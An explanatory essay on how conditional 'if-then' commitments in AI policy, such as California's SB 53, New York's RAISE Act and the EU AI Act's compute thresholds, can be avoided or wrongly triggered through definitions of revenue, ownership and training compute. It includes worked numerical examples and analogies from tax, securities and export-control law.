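# How conditional commitments in AI policy can be avoided or triggered by technicalities

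## What conditional commitments are and the two ways they fail

A conditional commitment, which writers on AI often call an "if-then commitment", is a promise or legal requirement of the form "if X happens, we must do Y". The condition X is the trigger, and the action Y is the duty. A trigger that is a level of some quantity or capability is called a threshold. Much of AI policy takes this form. In 2024, for instance, sixteen AI companies promised to set thresholds for the severe risks that their models might pose, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Holden Karnofsky, 2024) reproduces the key text of the pledge.

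Conditional commitments are attractive because they require little until the trigger is met, but this also makes them fragile, because everything depends on how the trigger is defined. Drafters usually cannot write the danger itself into a promise or a statute, so they use a proxy, such as an amount of computing, a test score or a kind of incident. The proxy can fail to match the danger, so a company may have no obligations while its model is dangerous, or extensive obligations while its model is harmless.

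### The six parts

Any such commitment can be analyzed by asking six questions: whom it binds, what it measures, which event triggers the duty, who judges whether that event has happened, what the bound party must then do, and how that party can get out of the commitment.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, addresses each of these. It binds any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a sufficiently large general-purpose model. The act measures a model's size by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and later rounds of training on the same model count towards it. The act places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies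 that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it.

Certain events then trigger specific duties. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. If it discovers a "critical safety incident", it has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, a policy that links what a model can do to the safeguards it needs.

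SB 53 gives no official the job of measuring a developer's compute or certifying a model as dangerous, so developers judge for themselves whether its definitions apply. Only the Attorney General can sue them afterwards, for at most $1 million per violation. The act also has several exits. A large developer may change its own framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

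Any one of these parts can fail while the other five work. For example, a perfectly measured compute threshold does little about a company that falls outside the revenue test, and a well-chosen trigger does little if the party that has to act on it doesn't want to.

### The case for making commitments conditional

The idea entered AI policy in 2023. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged the major AI companies to lay out "if-then" commitments until regulation was ready. These would state the specific safety measures a company would take if its models reached specific "red-line capabilities", and the details would be independently scrutinized. The first such company policies appeared late that year. Karnofsky, who had worked on the concept with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote the fullest public case for it in 2024. He disclosed that he was married to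 the president of Anthropic and had financial exposure, through her, to both Anthropic and OpenAI.

His argument starts from a disagreement over when AI might help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. Some people thought it might happen soon, and others thought it was decades away or would never happen. Requiring strong safeguards on every model would burden many harmless ones, but waiting until the danger was evident would leave no time to build the safeguards, some of which were still open research problems. A conditional commitment lets both camps agree to the same document. Those who expect the danger soon also expect the safeguards soon, while the others think they are agreeing to little more than a programme of tests. The commitment also helps companies plan, since a developer that expects a dangerous capability by a certain year knows when its security team has to be ready.

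In one of Karnofsky's examples, the commitment is triggered when a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. Once a model has this ability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release the model, or even keep it.

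The ideal test of that trigger would give novices the model and ask them to make the weapon, but nobody can run that test. Developers therefore use substitutes, ranging from laboratory exercises with harmless materials to question-and-answer tests. Question-and-answer tests are much easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the trigger, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it.

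Karnofsky conceded that he did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wanted regulation to take over. He also thought conditional commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop complying if a developer that had made no such commitments came close to building more capable models. Anthropic's policy at the time included a commitment to pause when its safeguards were not ready, which the company later dropped.

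Conditional commitments nevertheless spread. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of company safety frameworks. Amazon's framework, for example, bars the public release of a model that meets its critical capability thresholds until appropriate mitigations are in place.

### Precise rules and open standards

Whoever drafts a trigger has to decide how much of its meaning to settle in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses this choice for law in general. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", gets its content afterwards, when a court applies it to what somebody did. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the court. People are also more likely to follow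 a rule, because they can easily find out what it requires.

That last advantage is also a weakness in a conditional commitment, because a developer that can easily learn what happens at 10²⁶ operations can just as easily learn how much training it can do without reaching that number. The California Legislature has told the state's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions in SB 53, to aim for ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply to itself before training begins. These are sensible goals, but most of them would also help a developer that plans to stop just short of the threshold.

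Vague triggers are harder to plan around than precise ones, and it is easier to argue about whether they have been met. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, quoted the thresholds then in force at three companies and wrote that they left "a lot of room for interpretation". OpenAI's threshold depended partly on whether a model "provides meaningfully improved assistance" to someone with basic training in a relevant field. An outside critic and a product team with a launch date will disagree about how much improvement is meaningful, and the wording does not rule out either answer.

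Karnofsky thought this was tolerable while models were weak, because a model that failed an easy biology quiz was far from the threshold on almost any reading. As models improve, easy tests no longer show that they are below the threshold, and the wording does not specify which harder test to use instead. He proposed attaching a "limit eval" to each trigger, meaning the hardest test that a developer could actually run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

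Kaplow distinguishes adding detail from adding precision. Both rules and standards can be simple or elaborate. When drafters respond to avoidance by adding sub-clauses to a threshold, the threshold becomes more complicated, but developers can still read all of it before they act.

### Missed triggers and false triggers

If the danger arrives but the trigger is not met, the duty never begins. Capability tests can fail this way because, as Karnofsky noted, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it when prompted differently, trained further or given better tools. Compute thresholds can fail this way because a small model may still be dangerous. In its findings to SB 53, the California Legislature said that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

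The opposite failure is a false trigger, where the trigger is met but the danger is absent. A model can pass a test of dangerous knowledge because it memorized similar questions during training, even if it couldn't help anyone cause harm. A developer that exceeds a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations must file the same reports for a mediocre model as for a highly capable one.

A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but is triggered by more harmless ones. Karnofsky advised leaving a buffer, so that the duty starts when tests suggest the capability is near. Erring toward false alarms seems right when a miss could mean mass casualties and a false alarm means delay and expense. But repeated false alarms give a company a reasonable argument for loosening the commitment.

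### Avoidance, evasion and drift

A trigger can go unmet because somebody arranged it, because somebody lied, or because the world changed. Tax authorities have long distinguished the first two, which they call avoidance and evasion. The IRS's *25.1.1 Overview/Definitions* (2021), part of the American tax agency's staff manual, treats avoidance as a taxpayer's right. The avoider "shapes and preplans events" within the law and conceals nothing, while evasion requires an affirmative act such as deceit or concealment. The UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) agrees about evasion but is much more critical of avoidance, which it describes as keeping to the letter of the law but not the spirit, often through contrived transactions with little other purpose. It exempts ordinary tax planning, where people use a relief as Parliament intended, and recognizes that some people make mistakes.

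The same distinctions carry over to AI. Imagine four developers, each reporting a model just under 10²⁶ operations:

- Alder needed no more compute than that for its product. This is ordinary planning.
- Birch cut its training short only to escape the duties, and recovered the lost ability by some route that the rule does not count. This is avoidance.
- Cedar went over the line and reported a lower number. This is evasion, and SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith.
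- Dogwood trained the model it would have trained anyway, but better methods now give a model of that size abilities that only far larger ones had when the legislature chose the number. This is drift, and nobody planned it.

The reported figure is the same in all four cases. Telling Birch from Alder requires evidence of motive, and catching Cedar requires access to the developer's records. This is one reason to hear a company's explanation before accusing it of dodging a commitment. Open breach can be identified without such evidence, because everyone can see that the trigger has been met and the company has not done what it promised.

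Drift is the only problem in the list that SB 53 schedules a response to. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. It set a June 1, 2026 deadline for public comments. The review produces recommendations to the Legislature, so the number won't change until lawmakers act.

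### An invented example: who shrinks to stay below a line

A developer's incentive to avoid a duty depends on how much of the duty applies as soon as the developer crosses the threshold. In an invented example, a law requires safety work costing $20 million from any developer that uses more than 100 units of training compute. A developer that uses 100 units owes nothing, but one that uses 101 must do the same $20 million of work as one that uses 500.

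Without the law, each developer would choose some training size. Training slightly less sacrifices little value, because the last few units are worth barely more than they cost, but larger cuts sacrifice much more. Suppose the value lost is $50,000 times the square of the number of units cut.

| Preferred size | Cut needed to reach 100 | Value lost by cutting | Cost of the duty if it does not cut | Cheaper choice |
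|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | None | None | None | Carry on as planned |
| 105 | 5 | $1.25 million | $20 million | Shrink |
| 115 | 15 | $11.25 million | $20 million | Shrink |
| 120 | 20 | $20 million | $20 million | No difference |
| 130 | 30 | $45 million | $20 million | Keep the size, accept the duty |
| 200 | 100 | $500 million | $20 million | Keep the size, accept the duty |

A developer will train a smaller model when the value lost is less than the cost of the duty. If *C* is the cost of the duty and *k* is the $50,000, the largest cut worth making is √(*C*/*k*), here √400, or 20 units. Developers that would have trained models between 100 and 120 units therefore train at 100 instead. Their models are almost as large as before, but the law requires no safeguards for them. The largest projects stay above the threshold, which is somewhat reassuring if danger grows with size but means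 very little if it does not.

A costlier duty widens the gap. When the duty costs $5 million, only developers within 10 units of the line shrink to avoid it, but at $80 million, those within 40 units do. Developers would therefore probably do little to avoid a law that mostly requires publishing and reporting, and much more to avoid triggering a promise to stop work altogether.

Cheaper substitutes for compute have the same effect. Suppose that distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, recovers three quarters of the value that a smaller run would lose. Then *k* falls to $12,500, the gap is again 40 units, and it is cheaper for the developer that wanted 130 units to shrink its run.

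The table also assumes that developers above the line do the safety work. A developer that cared only about money would compare the cost of the work with the penalty for skipping it. If penalties were capped at $1 million per violation, as in California, every developer in the table that wanted more than 100 units would lose less from a single violation than from shrinking or complying. Repeated violations and a damaged reputation would add to the cost of skipping the work.

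### The main instruments

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's counterpart to SB 53 on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators pass agreed amendments bringing it closer to California's act, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

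MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version adopted California's definition of covered models. The original version had required both training compute above 10²⁶ operations and compute costs above $100 million. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that the size threshold for developers is again $500 million in revenue.

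| Instrument | Trigger | Duty | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | A model reaches a capability threshold that the developer has defined | Put stronger security and deployment safeguards in place, or hold back release | The developer |
| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue, affiliates included | Publish transparency reports and report critical incidents within 15 days; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | The developer at first, then the Attorney General in court |
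| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | California's definition of a covered model; a $500 million size test for developers | Publish safety plans and transparency reports; report incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, at which the act presumes systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission |
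| US chip export controls | Export of a chip above set performance limits to a restricted destination | Obtain a licence before shipping | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security |

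## Who is bound: company size, affiliates and ownership

Unlike a voluntary pledge, which binds whoever signed it, a statute has to describe the companies it binds, because it must also cover ones that do not exist yet. These descriptions rely on facts such as who trained a model, how much a company earned and who owns it. A company can change any of these facts by reorganizing, without making the model less dangerous.

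### Two classes of developer in California and New York

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer based on its training compute, and a large frontier developer if it also has more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates. The compute test applies to any "person" who has begun training and intends to pass the threshold, even before reaching it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the act.

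A smaller developer's transparency report need only list a website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, and must also regularly tell the state about risks from using its models internally.

The civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the act. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for raising concerns, and the Attorney General could perhaps use California's general law against unlawful business practices.

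Late in the legislative process, legislators raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

New York's final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies both tests. Under the version Governor Hochul first signed, a "large developer" was a company that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on compute for such models, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. The switch from spending to revenue narrowed the group with the heavier duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

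Unlike California, New York defines "person", and its definition includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert". Neither state defines "control", although the meaning of "affiliate" depends on it.

Both acts add up the revenue of affiliates, but neither expressly adds up their computing. Suppose a company trains a model with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and hands it to a sister company, which trains it with another 0.6 × 10²⁶. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but on a literal reading neither company has used enough to be a frontier developer, so their revenue is irrelevant. In New York the two companies are very probably a group acting in concert, and therefore one person. A California court might reach the same result, since SB 53 is to be construed liberally, but it would have less statutory text to support it.

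### The European rule on modified models

The EU AI Act binds the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company of any size can be a provider, though smaller companies get some relief under the act. A July 2026 amendment extended that relief to "small mid-cap" firms, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports.

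Many companies adapt models that someone else trained, but the act does not specify when this makes a company the provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

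| Compute used to train the original | Modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 × 10²⁵ operations | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Unknown, model with systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Unknown, other general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10²² |

The European Commission made the limit relative because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It set the limit high so that most fine-tuning would bring no new duties, according to its *General FAQ*.

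The allowance therefore grows with the model. A company that adapts a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations can use another 10²⁶ before it meets the test, the same amount that California allows for a whole model before its act applies. If the company did not know the original figure, it would meet the test after a thirtieth as many additional operations. A developer that tells its customers how much compute it used may therefore allow them to use much more compute before they meet the test.

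The one-third figure is only an indicator of whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission could argue that a powerful modification that uses less compute also counts. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties. For other models, the new duties cover only the modification.

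A developer cannot escape its obligations by hiring a contractor to modify the model, because the test covers only companies that are distinct from the original provider and not acting on its behalf. The Commission treats control of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as an important sign of who is actually modifying the model.

### A laboratory with money but no sales

A laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, spend $2 billion of it training a frontier model, and sell nothing. Investment is not revenue, so California and New York would both give it the lighter duties and exempt it from their main penalties. New York's original definition would have classed it as large. Under EU law, the laboratory would become a provider as soon as it put the model on the EU market, whatever its income, but it would probably have no provider's duties while it used the model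 only for research.

This is a weakness in the revenue test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) list as an advantage of compute thresholds that they pick out the developers with the most resources, because computing costs money. The revenue test then exempts some of those developers from the heavier duties because their money came from investors instead of customers. The California Legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but a laboratory with $2 billion to spend on training is not such a company. The Department of Technology could raise the problem in its yearly review, which is meant to ensure that "large frontier developer" still applies to "well-resourced" developers.

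An investor's revenue could push a laboratory over the $500 million threshold, but only if the investor controls the laboratory. Even a large stake may not give control. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and the relationship had stayed short of control under merger law at each stage. OpenAI earns far more than $500 million by itself, so it exceeds the threshold with or without Microsoft's revenue. For a laboratory without sales, however, whether a similar stake counts as control could decide which duties apply.

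Federal securities rules define "affiliate" in almost the same words as SB 53, and they define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through shares, contracts or otherwise. If a California court adopted that definition of control, board seats, vetoes and an exclusive computing contract would all be evidence of it.

The sample text in Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) instead covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would cover the laboratory without sales. It would also remove a delay in the state laws, under which a company that first passes $500 million in 2026 does not become "large" until 2027.

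### Joint ventures and separate training companies

Suppose three companies, each with $400 million in revenue, set up a joint venture to train a frontier model and own a third of it each. The venture itself has no revenue. In California, whether it counts as a large developer depends on who controls it. If none of the owners does, the countable revenue is zero. If one does, it is $400 million, which is still below the threshold. The venture is a large developer only if the three control it jointly, which brings the total to $1.2 billion.

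Under New York's definition of "person", a joint venture can be a developer, but the definition doesn't specify whose revenue counts. The state could argue that the three owners are a group acting in concert, that the group is the developer, and that its revenue is $1.2 billion. That reading seems fair, but others are possible. Under the Commission's guidelines, the coordinator of a consortium is usually the provider, but the consortium itself might be, depending on the case.

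A developer could also put training and selling into different companies. Suppose Trainer builds the model, and Seller licenses it and collects the money from customers. If one parent owns both, the split makes no difference under the state laws, because the two are affiliates and Seller's revenue counts toward Trainer's total. But if the companies have different owners, and only a long exclusive contract connects them, Trainer's only revenue is its licence fee, which the two could agree to keep below $500 million. Seller is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, because it has not trained a model. Whether such a contract amounts to control is again uncertain, and New York could again argue that the companies are acting in concert.

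The EU rules handle this arrangement better:

- If Seller commissioned the model and markets it under its own name, Seller is the provider.
- If Trainer built the model independently and supplies it to Seller in the EU, Trainer is the provider.
- If Trainer supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use there, Seller becomes the provider when it puts a product containing the model on the EU market.

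Reorganizing can change who has the duties, but somebody has them in each case.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the objection that developers might divide their spending among several companies. They replied that courts and regulators already deal with this kind of evasion. Courts can "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners responsible for what their company owes, labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer, and banking regulators test for common control. They also thought bad-faith splitting would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

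Regulators would probably notice if a famous laboratory split in two. Noticing may not be enough if each half has its own shareholders and a plausible business reason to exist, because the doctrines they list mostly concern companies that share owners or managers.

### Counting Facebook's shareholders

American securities law has an older version of this problem. Section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1964, requires a private company to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish regular financial reports once it has enough shareholders. In 2011 the threshold was over $10 million in assets and 500 holders of one class of shares. The SEC counted the names on the company's shareholder list, known as holders "of record", so an investment vehicle with a thousand investors could count as one holder.

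In January 2011 Goldman Sachs, which had just invested in Facebook at a valuation of $50 billion, was preparing a vehicle through which its clients could invest up to $1.5 billion more. The vehicle would add only one name to Facebook's list of shareholders. Under its anti-avoidance rule, the SEC would count the investors individually if Facebook knew, or had reason to know, that they were using the vehicle primarily to avoid registration. That primary purpose would have been hard to prove, because a pooled vehicle is also a convenient way to manage many investors.

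Goldman soon withdrew the offer from its American clients, saying that heavy press coverage might conflict with the rules on private offerings, which are separate from the 500-holder test. Facebook said that even before Goldman invested, it had expected to pass 500 holders during 2011, and that it would start publishing financial reports by the end of April 2012. It filed to go public in February 2012. Facebook's account makes it unlikely that the vehicle was meant to avoid registration permanently, but it did let Facebook take money from many people without counting them as holders.

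In April 2012, the JOBS Act raised the threshold for the duty to 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not "accredited" investors (mostly wealthy people and institutions). Shares that employees received as pay no longer count. Congress did not change the SEC's method of counting names on a list, but it asked the agency whether it had enough power to enforce the anti-avoidance rule. SEC staff concluded that it did. Companies then had less need for pooled vehicles, but a vehicle could still count as one holder.

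### Companies that stay small

There is also statistical evidence, from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, that companies limit their size to escape a duty. Congress passed the act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers to assess their company's internal financial controls and an outside auditor to check that assessment. Complying was expensive, especially for small companies. The SEC applied the section to larger companies from late 2004 but repeatedly postponed it for most companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) below $75 million.

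Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, studied US-listed companies that could put off section 404 by keeping their float under $75 million. Compared with a control group, some of the companies under the threshold invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders, reduced the number of shares held by outsiders, announced more bad news and reported lower earnings, all of which would tend to keep the float down.

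Most of these differences could arise without any avoidance. A company with poor prospects has fewer projects worth investing in, more idle cash to return, lower earnings and more bad news to announce. The control group rules out this explanation only if the two groups would otherwise have behaved alike, and very small listed companies are unusual in many ways. The drop in outsiders' shares is harder to explain by poor prospects, although insiders also buy when they think the price is low. The best evidence for avoidance is that all five differences are in the direction it would produce. But differences between groups cannot show that any particular company was avoiding the rule.

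AI developers have less reason to do this. A laboratory with $450 million in revenue is usually growing fast, and turning away customers to stay under $500 million would cost it far more than writing a safety framework. The laboratory might defer some income from December to January, which would postpone the heavier duties by a year. Avoidance through ownership looks like the larger risk because it need not reduce sales.

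### Subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List

Export controls show how hard it can be to keep an ownership rule in force. Exporters need a licence to supply specified goods to the foreign companies and other parties on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. For years a listing applied only to the company it named, so a separately incorporated subsidiary could go on buying, although officials told exporters to treat the connection as a warning sign. It could be legal for the subsidiary to use the goods in its own business, but passing them on to its listed parent would have been evasion.

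In September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or through other companies, by listed parties. Stakes add up, so two listed companies with 25 percent each are enough. A listed company can keep a 49 percent stake without automatically bringing the subsidiary under the rule, even if it runs the subsidiary in practice. The rule can also produce false triggers by restricting a half-owned subsidiary whose business is unrelated to the reason for its parent's listing. A test based on control would handle both cases better, but exporters would find it much harder to apply to foreign customers.

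The rule was in effect for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year in November 2025, after the United States and China had agreed to a trade truce. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but days beforehand the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. The notice gives no reason for the extension, but says that the bureau had not considered the public comments on the original rule and that the law lets it make such changes without asking for comments.

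DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce, and China's actions support that reading. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on November 9 China's Ministry of Commerce extended its suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, also for two months. The ministry did the same for measures against 11 entities on a separate list, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), and linked both decisions to trade talks with the United States. For now, a listing again covers only the company it names, and the reasons seem to have little to do with whether subsidiaries are a real risk.

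The bureau has meanwhile used another kind of ownership test in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing to certain foreign customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one. A Chinese company cannot avoid this test by registering a subsidiary in Singapore. It would have to move its headquarters or put a foreign parent above itself, which is far more difficult.

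## How training compute is counted and how models stay under the line

In California and New York, a company's revenue and ownership matter only once it has crossed the compute threshold, so whether the law covers it depends heavily on which operations count toward that threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Language models tend to improve predictably as developers train larger ones on more data, which takes more compute. Researchers call these relationships scaling laws. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes compute thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to identify potentially dangerous models, using compute as a proxy for capability.

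Compute is also a practical measure because developers have to plan and reserve it well ahead. They usually know before training ends whether a model will pass a threshold, whereas dangerous abilities can't be tested until there is a model to test. The EU AI Act makes use of this advance knowledge by requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

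The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10²⁶. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU threshold at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded the American one. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that a model below it does too. The American definitions don't cover any model below their threshold.

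### Estimating the compute of a model

For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

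Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations, which is just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Training the same model on 18 trillion tokens takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the threshold. The model crosses the EU threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, but would need about 167 trillion to cross the American threshold of 10²⁶.

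A developer that stopped at 15 trillion tokens to stay below the threshold would give up very little performance. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Increasing compute by 20 percent therefore lowers the loss by only about 2.7 percent.

A model's total size alone does not determine whether it crosses the line either. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* counts only those. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 50 billion.

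Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of major AI companies, accepts both the formula and a rougher method, which multiplies the number of chip-days by the chip's peak speed. The rougher method gives a higher number because chips rarely run at their peak. For example, 12,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second could do about 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If they ran at 40 percent of that speed, the true figure would be about 4.1 × 10²⁵. The forum suggests using the rough method first and the precise one when a model might be close to a threshold. That is reasonable, but it means a developer would look for a more exact number mainly when the first one was inconvenient.

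### Distillation

In distillation, developers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can acquire abilities that took far more compute to produce the first time.

In an invented example, a developer trained the teacher, which has 1 trillion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens, using 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The student has 50 billion parameters and is also trained on 20 trillion tokens, 3 trillion of which the teacher generated. By the formula, training the student takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating the 3 trillion tokens takes another 6 × 10²⁴, because the teacher needs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates.

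| What the count includes | Total | EU threshold (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 6 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| The student's training and the teacher's writing | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |
| Both of these and the teacher's own training | 1.32 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |

EU law probably requires the middle count. Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, counts the compute used to generate synthetic data as training compute, and a teacher's answers are synthetic data. But Pistillo and Villalobos point out that the act does not address reusing an existing model as a teacher, so it gives no clear basis for adding the compute that trained it.

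According to the definitions on the California Department of Technology's page, SB 53 counts compute from "the original training run" and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding model. A student model that starts with fresh parameters is not a modified version of its teacher, so the first row is the natural reading. A court might decide that the developer also "used" the teacher's compute to train the student, but few developers would expect that when planning a run.

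If one company trained both models, it is already a frontier developer in California because of the teacher, but it would not have to publish a transparency report when it released the student. If the student's developer bought the teacher's answers from another company, it might not be a frontier developer.

Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a company that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a student model distilled from it that falls below the threshold. California's act would still cover this company, because it defines a frontier developer by what the company trains, whether or not the model is released. But to enforce the act, a regulator would have to find out that the teacher existed.

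The amount of compute that distillation saves is uncertain. In one experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. Another team distilled a smaller model from Meta's LLaMA2-7B with 50 times less compute, but using less compute does not prove that the smaller model is equally capable. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce compute by up to about ten times, but concede that most of the underlying experiments did not set out to measure this.

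They recommend that lawmakers allow for a saving of that size when applying thresholds to reused models. If a regulator multiplied the hypothetical student's 6 × 10²⁴ operations by ten, the result would be 6 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold and below the American one. Adding the teacher's whole training compute would be cruder, because every student of that teacher would have all 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations added to its total, even if it had learned from only a few pages of the teacher's output.

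### Earlier models and synthetic data

A developer can also start from the parameters of an existing model and keep training. SB 53 clearly counts the earlier and later training together. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and later adds 4 × 10²⁵ to make the next version, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the new version is a frontier model. The EU AI Act also refers to "cumulative" compute. President Biden's now-defunct Executive Order 14110, which first used the 10²⁶ threshold in the United States, did not make clear whether later training counted.

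Reusing an earlier model still saves some compute even when the compute used to train that model is counted. Pistillo and Villalobos report that growing a larger model out of a smaller one can save between 20 and 76 percent of the compute. Both models may be below a threshold that an equally capable model trained from scratch would have passed. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, researchers have built on an earlier system to match its performance with 10 to 15 times less compute and to surpass it with two to five times less.

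The AI Act's recital lists synthetic data generation as part of training compute, while SB 53 does not mention it. In California, a developer could argue that text a model wrote months before training began was not part of the original training run. Generating synthetic data can be expensive. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, list it among the expenses that come before the final run, along with experiments and models the developer never releases.

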